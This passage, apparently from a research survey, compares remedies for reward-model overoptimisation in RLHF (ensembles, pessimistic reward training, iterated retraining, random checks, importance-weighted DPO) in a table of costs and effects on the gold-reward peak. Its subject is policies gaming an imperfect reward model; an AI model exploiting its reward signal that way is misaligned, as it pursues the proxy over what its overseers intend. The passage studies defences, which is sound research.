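The remedies differ in whether they add information about the policy's new responses. Iterated training and random checks do, at the cost of more judgements. This makes them the more plausible ways to raise the peak when the original data don't cover the responses that matter. The other methods rely on existing comparisons and mostly add computation:

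| Remedy | Optimisation tested | Main cost | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | PPO and best-of-n | Several scores per response | Delayed, often raised |
| Pessimistic reward training | PPO and best-of-n | Many samples while training the reward model | Collapse avoided; raised in some tests |
| Iterated retraining | PPO | New comparisons every round | Delayed and raised |
| Reweighted comparisons | PPO | Repeated reward-model training | Raised in reported tests |
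| Policy's hidden states | RLOO and GRPO | Small updates at every step | Not measured |
| Random checks | RLOO | Thousands of reliable scores | Plateau raised |
| Importance-weighted DPO | DPO and related methods | Little extra computation | Delayed |

The best-of-n results for ensembles and pessimistic reward models would also hold for a perfect clone of best-of-n. Iterated retraining is easy to combine with repeated cloning because both collect new responses every round. But none of these trials measured a cloned policy's gold reward with and without the remedy, so they can't show whether cloning needs less protection than policy gradient or benefits less from it.
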